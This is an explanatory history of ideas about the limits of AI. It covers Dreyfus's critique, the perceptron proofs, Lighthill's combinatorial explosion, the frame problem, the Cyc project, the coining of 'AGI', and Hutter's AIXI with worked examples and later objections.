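Dreyfus thought translation was typical of the whole field. He saw striking success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns in game playing and problem solving too. He wrote that pattern recognition had not had even the easy early successes. A well-known AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy.

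The comparison undermines Simon's "moderate extrapolation", because early success is evidence of later success only if the same method can achieve both. To show that the method would fail, Dreyfus needed separate evidence that human skill differs in kind from what the programs were doing.

Dreyfus's best example is a chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then works through possible moves one by one. Dreyfus called this move-by-move search "counting out" and accepted that computers can do it. But the player had "zeroed in" on the undefended rook without checking every piece and its defenders. If he had found it by rapid unconscious counting, Dreyfus asked, why would he then switch to slow conscious counting instead of continuing unconsciously?

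He attributed this ability to "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of the whole board that directs attention to part of it. He thought digital programs also lacked people's ability to tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and their ability to use context to narrow the meaning of an ambiguous expression without first making it completely precise.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued more generally that skill cannot consist of following rules. To apply a rule, a person must recognise that the situation calls for it. If that recognition depends on another rule, the person needs a further rule to apply that one, and so on. At some point, people must recognise the situation without using a rule.

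This is a good objection to rules such as "attack where the opponent looks weak", which only help someone who can already recognise weakness. But a computer's circuits execute its basic instructions without judgement, so the regress stops there. A program can use such instructions to adjust millions of numbers until its output matches examples of weak positions. It then recognises weakness without containing any rule that mentions it. Dreyfus did not distinguish the rules that operate the machine from rules about the subject, and concluded that digital computers were unsuitable. His table of intelligent activities lists "None" as the suitable kind of program for the group that includes translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns.

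He thought the obstacle was conceptual but not permanent. He expected progress to come from an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the brain. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who could not make gold from lead by chemical means. He noted that physicists did so centuries later, but only after they learned to work on the atomic nucleus.

Brey writes that Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously, and that Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In 1967 an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus, but this proved little about his argument, since he had granted that programs could count out moves. Later systems are a stronger test. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperform people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation, all except problem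 solving. He points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions. It combines this with a search through possible moves, much as Dreyfus described people zeroing in and then counting out. Such systems run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought could not work this way. But they learn their judgement from examples or practice, which supports his view that programmers could not write it down.

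### What Minsky and Papert proved

Researchers had been building learning machines since the 1950s. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two schools, one that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, and another that took learning as its model and relied on statistics. The second school's best-known machine was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, whose limits Minsky and Papert analysed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

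A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. The simplest task that defeats it is exclusive-or, which requires an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

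- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works and training cannot find one.

Rosenblatt's machines were somewhat more powerful because they could weigh the outputs of fixed detectors, each of which looked at several inputs. Minsky and Papert showed that this does not help much with parity, the task of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd. If there are n inputs and no detector looks at more than k of them, the weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are active, so averaging the sum over every reordering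 of the inputs still gives the right answers. The average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of active inputs. As that number goes from 0 to n, the polynomial must cross the machine's decision threshold n times, but it can cross at most k times. So k must be at least n, and some detector must look at every input.

These obstacles are mathematical and still hold for the machines they describe, but not for a network whose middle layer can learn. Two middle units are enough to compute exclusive-or. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second outputs 1 if both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

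Minsky and Papert knew that their proofs did not cover multilayer networks. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's attractive properties, including its learning rule, would carry over to many layers. They described their view that the extension was "sterile" as an intuitive judgement, and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. The judgement turned out to be wrong in the 1980s, when backpropagation made the middle layers trainable. In 1989 mathematicians proved that one middle layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as required. The proof guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Translation systems and large language models now both use multilayer networks.

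### How the theorem became a verdict on neural networks

Many people came to believe that the book had proved much more. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how this happened. Specialists had interpreted the results in various ways, but according to the official version, Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version succeeded because of the rise of symbolic AI, the approach based on rules and logic. Symbolic AI was becoming an established discipline with its own funding and authorities, and the official version helped to justify its position. When research on neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

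Olazaran's earlier chapter, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a term historians of technology use for a component that lags behind and holds back the whole system. The term suggests a place to concentrate effort, whereas in the official version the same gap was a reason to stop. The official version can also become hard to refute, because once funders accept it, few people have the money to look for the missing training procedure.

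Institutional interests are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the technical difficulty was real and the computers of the time were too slow for large networks. Papert (1988) disputes the standard history and compares it to a fairy tale that assigns him a role, though he admits that he is not a neutral observer.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The British mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the field for the UK's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He concluded that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought one general cause was that researchers had not recognised the implications of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. British public funding for the field fell sharply afterwards.

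Chess is a simple example. Suppose each player has 30 legal moves in every position. A program that looks d moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, must examine 30^d final positions. The times below assume a computer that examines a million positions per second.

| Moves ahead | Final positions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | Less than a second |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10^11 | About 8 days |
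| 12 | 5.3 × 10^17 | About 17,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would search only about two moves further in the same time, because two more moves multiply the work by 900.

Lighthill was more concerned with programs that have to reason about the world. A program that stores 100 facts and tries every ordered chain of three must check a million chains, and one that stores 10,000 facts must check a trillion. Bar-Hillel had argued that machines need vast knowledge, but according to Lighthill, the relevant part becomes harder to find with each addition.

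McCarthy and colleagues had already seen the basic difficulty in 1955. They noted that a machine that can test whether a proposed answer to a problem is valid can solve it by trying all possible answers in order, but they called this method inefficient and asked for a theory that would measure how complex a calculation is. Stephen Cook and Richard Karp supplied an important part of that theory in 1971 and 1972, just before Lighthill's report, and Leonid Levin reached similar results independently in the Soviet Union.

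The theory concerns problems whose proposed answers are easy to check. One example is whether a round trip through 20 cities can be shorter than a given length. Anyone can check a proposed trip by adding up the distances, but there are about 6 × 10^16 trips to try. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists call the class of problems with easily checked answers NP. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it by an easy procedure. An easy method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give an easy method for all of them. Karp listed 21 such problems, including versions of packing and scheduling, and the round-trip problem is also NP-complete. Nobody has found an easy method for any of them. Most theorists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

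NP-completeness makes Lighthill's objection mathematically precise but narrower. Like the proof about halting programs, it concerns only methods that must be right in every case. Many practical cases have structure that a program can exploit. In 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points from a computer-chip design and proved it was the shortest possible, although listing every tour would have been infeasible.

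Alpha-beta pruning also avoids much of the search in chess by abandoning a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already examined. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, looking 12 moves ahead takes about 1.5 × 10^9 final positions, or 24 minutes on the same computer, and gives the same result as the full search. The search still grows exponentially with depth, so pruning only postpones the explosion. A program that considers only the five most promising moves in each position needs about four minutes, but it may miss a winning sacrifice. Dreyfus objected in 1965 that the heuristics of the time either excluded good moves or left the growth unchecked. Better programs needed a way to judge which moves were worth examining. Programmers could write down only part of that judgement for chess, and AlphaGo Zero later learned it for Go by playing against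 itself.

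## 1969 to the 1990s: the frame problem and the attempt to write down common sense

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, wanted to use logic to give machines common sense. A program would store what it knew as logical statements and choose its actions by proving that they would lead to its goal. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, which they called the frame problem.

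In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. The two researchers wrote down what each action achieves but could not prove that the person would end up in conversation. Their statements did not imply that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, so they had to add that as a further assumption.

### Counting what stays the same

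The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A program has one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour and another that moving an object gives it the new position. It can prove that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

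The obvious remedy is to add statements, known as frame axioms, about what each action leaves alone. Suppose a program knows four actions and four properties of a box:

| Action | Position | Colour | Lid | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | changes | same | same | same |
| Paint | same | changes | same | same |
| Open | same | same | changes | same |
| Fill | same | same | same | changes |

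Four statements describe the changes, and twelve more describe what stays the same. With M actions and N properties, the number of frame axioms approaches M × N, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. If a program represents 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes three properties, its programmers need 300 statements about what changes and 99,700 about what doesn't. A computer can store that many, but somebody has to write them, and each new property requires up to 100 more.

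### Solutions to the logical problem

People seem to follow a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion. If a program using classical logic has proved that moving a box preserves its colour, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when it receives the information that someone moved the box into a pot of paint.

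Logicians therefore developed systems that let a program withdraw conclusions. An early idea was to assume that things stay as they are, and to prefer the account of events with the fewest unexplained exceptions to that rule. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this can fail. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. In the expected account, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. In another, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. The death in the first account and the unloading in the second each count as one exception, so the method gives no grounds for preferring the first.

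Raymond Reiter later developed a solution that uses one statement for each property, listing everything that can change it. For the colour of the box, the statement is:

The box has colour c after an action if and only if the action painted it c, or it already had colour c and the action did not paint it another colour.

Four statements of this kind replace all sixteen in the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several adequate solutions now exist and the logical problem is more or less solved, although a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. In this case, at least, two decades of technical work largely solved a problem that had looked fundamental.

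But Reiter's statement is correct only if its list of causes is complete. If nobody thought of the pot of paint, the program will conclude that the box kept its colour.

### The problem of relevance

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor thought the logical problem was part of a larger one. Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true when it acts. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is, but it can ignore the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot must update the spoon's location too. A robot could check all its beliefs after each movement if it had a few hundred, but not if it had as many as a person.

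Most symbolic programs avoid the search by updating what an action is known to change and leaving the rest alone. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It saves time, but the robot may still have the spoon recorded as being in the cupboard when it is no longer there.

The robot could instead check only the relevant beliefs, but relevance depends on what it is trying to do. Moving the cup matters for making tea because the robot can now fill the cup, and for cleaning the cupboard because the move frees shelf space. Programmers could write rules for recognising the task, but those rules would themselves have to pick out the relevant features of the situation, which is the regress that Dreyfus had described. Fodor argued that relevance cannot be fixed in advance, because any belief might turn out to bear on any other, as happens in science. He regarded this as a fundamental barrier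 to explaining such thinking as computation.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning off the refrigerator then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The formalism can handle this, since a logician can record the change in one line, but the example shows that the assumption works only if someone chooses sensible properties.

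McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, as any beginner at chess does, so a machine need not do better. Fodor answered that appealing to human limits does not tell anyone where to draw the boundary. That is a good answer if the aim is to explain human thought, but a builder needs only a procedure that selects relevant facts about as well as people do, even if no one can state the principle behind it. Nobody had such a procedure in the 1980s, so the obstacle was conceptual, but Fodor did not prove that none exists.

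### Whether systems that learn still face the problem

The logical problem does not arise for a neural network, because it has no list of statements to prove things from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the wider problem owes much of its importance to the assumption that thinking consists of operations on stored sentences, though some philosophers argue that networks face it too.

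Training makes a network respond to some features of its input and ignore others. Nobody has to write rules for what is relevant, but the features that mattered in training may not be the ones that matter in an unfamiliar situation. The robot's difficulty with the spoon can also return in a harness that stores notes during a long task, because if an action makes an old note false, something has to find and correct it. Experiments can measure how often a system fails in these ways.

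In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) denies that more computing power will overcome the limits of neural networks. Bui calls them "static function approximators" and attributes the failure of AGI forecasts to a misunderstanding of what intelligence requires. Like Fodor, Bui treats the obstacle as conceptual. But a fixed function can respond to context that is part of its input, so being static does not by itself prevent a network from identifying what is relevant.

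### Lenat's plan for Cyc

Douglas Lenat took a more practical view and thought that common sense should be written down. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In his talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat said he wanted computers to amplify people's minds, as engineering had amplified their muscles, rather than replace people.

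*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) addressed the weaknesses of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow field such as diagnosing infections. These programs often performed well, but they were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. When people meet an unexpected problem, they fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy. A doctor who is stuck, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it. Lenat and his colleagues wanted to give programs enough knowledge to do the same.

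They doubted that a program could acquire this knowledge by itself. Lenat (1995) later explained in *CYC* that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing. Understanding language also requires prior knowledge. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Lenat also cited Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. He proposed to "prime the pump" by entering about a million statements by hand, so that Cyc could start learning from text in the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and Shepherd thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

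The 1985 plan estimated that encoding a one-volume encyclopedia would take 150 person-years, a figure others could check. Such an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, mostly one paragraph long, and the plan assumed that a worker could encode one paragraph a day, 200 days a year. The estimate did not include the first part of the work, which the researchers would do themselves more slowly.

Most of the difficulty came from knowledge that the articles leave out. For an article on coke (the fuel), the team recorded that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that an industrial process normally produces something worth more than its ingredients. Another example was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect them, a program must know that Wellington outlived Napoleon, that people react only to events they have heard about, and that news of famous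 people travels.

In autumn 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, they would need only one new entry for every ten articles. They said they would have to rethink the whole project if they could not represent an example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of article within a few years.

### What went into Cyc

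By 1995 Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and contained roughly a million handwritten statements built from 100,000 concepts. Lenat warned against judging progress by the number of statements, since one general statement can replace many particular ones. For example, Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that people in one are unlikely to be in another made a separate rule for each pair unnecessary.

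The team also had to change the design as they worked. They had planned to store knowledge as frames, records with labelled slots, but found it awkward to express what someone believes, or that one town lies between two others. They moved to a richer logical language and gave up the guarantee that the program would find every valid conclusion. They had attached a numerical certainty to each statement, which became unmanageable when dozens of people were inventing the numbers. They had also tried to make statements independent of context, but "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false in the dark and during heart surgery, so they eventually attached each statement to the contexts in which it holds.

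The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had criticised the project in 1991, in a review of a paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. He objected that they went from broad intuitions about knowledge to detailed proposals and skipped the difficult theory in between. In particular, he thought they had neglected how the meaning of a statement depends on its use and circumstances. The addition of contexts suggests that he had identified a real gap, but Lenat's team dealt with it without a general theory of meaning. They handled time and causality the same way, by writing several small theories that covered the common cases.

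In 1995 Lenat described working prototypes, including one that searched personnel records for absurdities such as an employee hired before birth. A later system helped the Cleveland Clinic look for patients suitable for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain each choice. The developers had to add new information to Cyc for this purpose, so the project does not show how much Cyc's general knowledge helped.

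Exceptions kept adding to the work. The rule that cats have four legs, for example, needs a qualification because some cats have lost one. In an article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, the journalist David Auerbach put Cyc at five million statements after more than 25 years, and reported Lenat's view that it would need 100 million to reason as a person does. At the rate of the first decade, 100 million statements would take 10,000 person-years. Lenat had expected to avoid most of that labour, because he thought a million statements would be enough for Cyc to begin learning from text.

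### What the outcome of Cyc shows

Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the project accumulated 30 million rules over 40 years, using 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Turing had allowed 3,000 person-years for his sixty programmers, so Cyc used about two thirds of that. Liu also writes, in a passage quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

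This is strong evidence against Lenat's forecast. The project entered far more knowledge than he had said would start the process of learning, and the process did not start as he had predicted. It is weaker evidence that people cannot write down common sense at all, because the failure may have had other causes. The statements may have been too few or badly chosen, or Cyc may have lacked a good way to find the ones it needed. Public tests might have separated these causes, but Cyc did not take part in them, and Liu complains of the company's secrecy. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* treats finding the relevant statements as a separate problem from collecting knowledge, since a machine also needs a mechanism for applying what it knows. A larger collection makes that search harder, as Lighthill had warned.

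Lenat may also have been right that a machine needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees, and treats how to encode and use that knowledge as a further question. In 1995 Lenat wrote that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary and that experience would settle it. He thought that learning programs would probably never scale up without a handwritten store of common sense. For sentences like the one about the police, experience has gone against him, because language models learned to interpret most of them from text, without such a store.

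### Knowledge as something to extract

Builders of expert systems called their work knowledge engineering. They interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, and described the slow part as a bottleneck in "knowledge acquisition". The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who began several years of fieldwork among them in 1986, found that they generally treated knowledge as a substance in the expert's head that a good interviewer could extract and put into a machine. When this went badly, they tended to blame the expert for being inarticulate or the method for being inefficient.

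Forsythe had a different explanation. What people say about their work often differs from what they do, and some of what they know lies in habits and in arrangements with colleagues, so an interview with one expert misses much of it. Relying on one expert also skips the question of whose knowledge the system should contain, since other specialists, nurses or patients might describe the same problem differently. People who see knowledge as a material to be extracted rarely consider these issues, and try only to extract it faster.

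The Cyc plan used similar language, and two of its steps begin with "Extract and Encode". Lenat and colleagues reported with surprise that most of the unstated knowledge was facts about things rather than procedures. Their choice of source may have produced this finding, because they had been reading encyclopedia articles, which mostly state facts about things. Their plan also excluded perceptual knowledge, such as what a scene looks like. They also drew up a tree of human goals, with preserving the species and the self near the top. They called it incomplete and naive but did not discuss whether people elsewhere would draw the same tree.

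### McCarthy's position

Lenat and his colleagues supported their case with a 1983 passage in which McCarthy said that expert systems lacked common sense and that common-sense facts and methods were "only very partially understood". They took this as a reason to start writing the facts down. McCarthy himself concluded that extending this understanding was the key problem facing the field.

McCarthy still thought so after the first decade of Cyc. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) argued that a robot with human-level intelligence would need a general view of the world to organise its facts, and that AI therefore needed many ideas that only philosophers had studied. In answers for general readers that he later kept on his website, he wrote that a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing many more programs of the existing kinds and assembling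 vast stores of facts in existing languages. Most researchers, he continued, believed that new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when it would happen.

McCarthy believed that human-level machines were possible, so he disputed only the claim that researchers already had the ideas needed to build them. His view does not imply that such machines were far off, since the missing ideas might come within a few years, possibly from people who were not working on a theory of common sense.

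## 2000 to 2017: the AGI research programme and a formal definition of intelligence

By 2000 most AI researchers worked on specific tasks, and few still pursued the broad goal of the Dartmouth proposal. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of papers by some of those few. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the book's provisional title was "Real AI". He thought this was too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks.

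The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the builders of systems such as Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel conceded, however, that no real system would ever be completely general.

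The book, as quoted by TRT World, defines AGI as systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree, solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This definition does not use humans as the standard. The editors distinguished their field from ordinary AI research by its focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". That phrase gives an aim and a timescale but leaves open whether researchers already had the ideas they needed.

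### Goertzel's designs and dates

Goertzel's own answer was CogPrime, a design that his open-source project OpenCog set out to build. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, offer a "practical roadmap" to AGI at the human level and beyond. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2014) describes the architecture in more than 500 pages. Several programs, each suited to a different kind of knowledge, work on a shared store, and a program that gets stuck can use results from the others. Goertzel called this cognitive synergy and expected it to keep the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described under control. The system would learn by controlling a body in a fairly rich world.

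The argument that this would be enough was thin. In *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel, Ke and colleagues sketch what they call a qualitative argument that a completed CogPrime would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience. *CogPrime Overview* more cautiously says that nobody can know how far the design will go, but that human-level intelligence is plausible once the system is complete, tuned and tested. A qualitative argument gives no estimate of the computing power or training required. The condition about tuning also makes failure hard to recognise, because a disappointing system may only need more tuning.

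Goertzel was more specific about dates. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is a period of extremely rapid progress driven by machines more intelligent than people. At a conference in 2009 he said that seven years were left, though The New Atlantis (2009) noted that this depended on people really trying. In another talk he proposed 2020, if funders made a concerted effort. AGI did not arrive by either date. Goertzel could reply that his project never received the effort he had asked for, so the missed dates don't show that the design was wrong. But his condition assumes that the project lacked only effort and money, and he had only the qualitative argument to support that assumption.

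Many of his colleagues were only a little more cautious. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. Assuming no new funding, 42 percent expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, between 2019 and 2029, and 38 percent expected one to have a third-grader's abilities in the same period, a difference of one person. The Turing test forecast has held up fairly well, since language models were conversing fluently well before 2029. But those models learned from huge amounts of text and did not come from integrated designs like CogPrime.

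Legg was closer to the methods that later succeeded. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he guessed that within ten years learned models would be powerful enough to fill the role of the brain's cortex in an AGI. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. So he thought a central component was still missing and expected it to come from machine learning rather than neuroscience.

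### A definition of the ideal agent

Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, thought the key problem was that researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess or solve NP-complete problems, but not to drive a car, because nobody had specified exactly what that task is. He offered a mathematical agent called AIXI as the missing definition.

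The agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, such as 1 for winning a game. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, without knowing in advance how the environment works. At step k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(-ℓ(q)).

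The terms have the following meanings:

- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- [r_k + … + r_m] is the total reward from now on.
- q is a program that might be generating everything the agent perceives. U is the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any such program.
- The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly these observations and rewards. A program that contradicts the agent's past drops out.
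- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The weight 2^(-ℓ(q)) halves with each additional bit, so simpler explanations count for more.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what might happen, and each max assumes that the agent will take the best action at that later step. "Arg max" selects the present action with the highest result.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and two programs fit everything so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. In the first program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the left gives nothing and the right gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button scores 4 × 1 = 4, the right scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI presses the left. If the right button gave 5 instead of 3 in the second program, AIXI would press the right.

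The weights come from Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth meeting and later published a general theory of prediction. Hutter combined this theory with the standard theory of how to plan when the probabilities are known. The length of the shortest program for the true environment limits how much AIXI can err while learning. If that length is K bits, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities add up to at most K × ln 2. For an environment of 1,000 bits the limit is 693, however long the agent lives, so the errors must eventually approach zero.

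Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(-K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent's way of acting, μ ranges over all computable environments, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale with a fixed maximum. An agent scores well if it succeeds in many environments, and AIXI has the highest possible score. The measure isn't defined in terms of human performance, and nobody knows what a person would score, so it doesn't set a score at which a machine counts as AGI.

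Hutter wrote that AIXI might overcome all the problems of earlier learning agents except the computational ones. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, with quotation marks because it is closer to a definition than to an algorithm. If he is right, the conceptual obstacle is gone, and the remaining task is to compute or approximate a known formula.

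### What the formula would cost

The calculation is impossible to complete, mainly because the last sum covers infinitely many programs, including some that run for ever without producing their next output. No procedure can identify all of those, for the same reason that none can tell for every program whether it will stop. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that have matched so far. The estimate would approach the right value, which is why Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable. But nobody could tell how close it was, because a five-bit program that is still running might later produce a match and add a weight of 1/32.

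Hutter therefore designed a bounded version called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. AIXItl accepts only programs it can prove never overestimate this reward, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits, by a measure based on such provable estimates.

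There are about 2^l programs to run, so each decision takes about t × 2^l steps. Hutter's first account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, treats 2^l as a constant factor, which theorists can often ignore, but here it accounts for most of the computation. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for a text of 125 characters, 2^l is about 10^301. Even if each program ran for only one step, a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 10^283 seconds for a single decision, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. If the same machine had one second per decision and gave each program a million steps, it could run programs of up to about 40 bits, or five characters.

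Hutter accepted that AIXItl, the bounded version, was intractable. His definition thus replaced a conceptual obstacle with a mathematical one, which AIXItl only made less severe.

### A version that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues made the idea practical by replacing both computationally demanding parts of the formula. The first is planning. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, looking ten steps ahead means considering 64^10, or about 10^18, possible futures. They sampled futures instead, concentrating on the actions that had looked best so far. Go programs already used a similar method.

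The second part is learning. Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with prediction trees, which predict the next bit of input from the last few bits. There are about 2 × 10^45 trees that use eight bits or fewer. An algorithm from data compression computes the weighted average of all their predictions, yet it updates only nine records for each new bit. This saving depended on a mathematical idea and could not have come from faster hardware.

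The resulting program learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games, and he thought a variant of this program could probably do it. In 2015 DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Joel Veness, reported that a single algorithm had learned 49 such games and reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on over half of them. But their algorithm used a deep neural network instead of prediction trees, and the network was trained from scratch for each game.

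The version that needs less computation also loses AIXI's generality. Veness and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind predicts well if its set of models includes a good model of the environment. But a tree that uses only recent bits cannot represent the effect of something the agent saw much earlier. Anyone building the agent therefore has to choose a set of models that is both practical to compute and suited to the real world. AIXI avoids that choice by including every program, so part of the conceptual problem returns when someone tries to build the agent.

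### Objections to the definition

The length of a program depends on the reference machine U, much as the length of a text depends on its language. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction in the long run, because enough data outweigh any difference between machines. It can still matter for an agent, because the agent's own actions determine what data it receives.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a poor choice of U can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly. Suppose that, for some choice of U, a very short program describes a world in which doing anything ends all reward forever. As long as doing nothing brings a little reward, AIXI keeps doing nothing and never collects evidence against that program. The limit on prediction errors still holds, because it covers only the actions AIXI takes.

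Leike and Hutter also weakened Hutter's earlier argument for AIXI that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in at least one. They proved that the same is true of every agent, including one that never does anything.

The same problem affects Legg and Hutter's measure. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that the choice of machine can make any agent optimal by their standard. Hutter had allowed "any reasonable U" as the machine, but "reasonable" has no accepted definition. AIXI is therefore not quite the theory without adjustable parameters that he described in 2003.

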